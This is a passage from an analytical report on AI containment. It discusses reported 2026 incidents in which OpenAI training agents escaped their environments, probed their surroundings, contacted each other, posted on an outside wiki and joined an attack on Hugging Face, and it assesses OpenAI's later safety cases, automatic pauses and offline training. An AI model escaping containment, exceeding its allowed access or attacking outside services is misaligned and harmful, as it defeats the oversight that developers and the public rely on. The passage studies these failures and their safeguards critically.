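The count of failures is also incomplete. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents after July and that the full extent of the September lapses was unclear. Some cases came to light only because outsiders found them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers discovered about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites in this episode, which the company admitted it had not disclosed publicly. OpenAI argues that the industry has no standard for disclosing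 such incidents (Fortune, 2026). If so, a company with few disclosed failures may have good containment, poor detection or a high threshold for disclosure.

Dividing dozens of incidents by the millions of past runs that OpenAI reviewed while investigating the July incident would not give a reliable escape rate. The fraction would be small, but the review covered many kinds of training and testing, whose environments and chances of escape may have been very different. One incident can also involve many runs. Kahn reports that thousands of agents got out in July and that hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counting July as one failure ignores most of those agents, while counting thousands of failures treats agents that were copying each other as independent.

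The rate probably also changed during training. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings and contacted each other increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident. An average over the whole run would have been too low for the finished model.

The incidents establish that certain events can happen, which is enough to reject any estimate that gave those events a probability of zero. They also show where an attack graph may contain errors. They cannot show whether the probability of escape is one in a thousand or one in a million.

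### What developers offer as evidence of containment

OpenAI wrote in its August account that it had "tested and validated" its environment before the July incident. That evidence was not enough, and the company has since changed its safeguards and the evidence it asks for.

The main change is wider use of safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a way to justify deploying a system in a particular setting. The guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28 apply the idea to training, before anyone deploys the model. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, summarises what they require:

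- The safety case must cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the environment contains it, and how monitoring works while it runs.
- Containment needs several layers, in the environment itself and in the infrastructure beneath it, with continuous attempts to find weaknesses.
- Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
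- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
- If a new problem, such as a new software flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

The automatic pause would not have helped on September 20, because it applies only to alerts that nobody acknowledges. A person acknowledged that alert within minutes, and the run continued anyway. The dissenting report could help with omitted routes, because someone looking for holes may think of uses for a service that its designers missed. It is less likely to reveal a false fact unless the dissenter can inspect the environment as well as the document.

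In October OpenAI described moving its most advanced training into offline environments, and on November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds would have made little difference on September 20, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop is more relevant, but the run on September 20 should also have stopped automatically. Evidence that the new mechanism works under realistic conditions would therefore be more useful than its specified speed.

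None of these measures comes with a probability of escape. 卜's summary of the guidelines mentions no numerical estimate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published one for its own environments. The figures they give are response times, counts of affected systems and comparisons of how often models misbehave. OpenAI is reluctant to promise the rigour of aviation or nuclear safety, where such probabilities are common, which is understandable because the inputs would be so poor. Any probability attached to the safety case for the September 20 run would have assumed that the model had no access to the live internet, when in fact it did.
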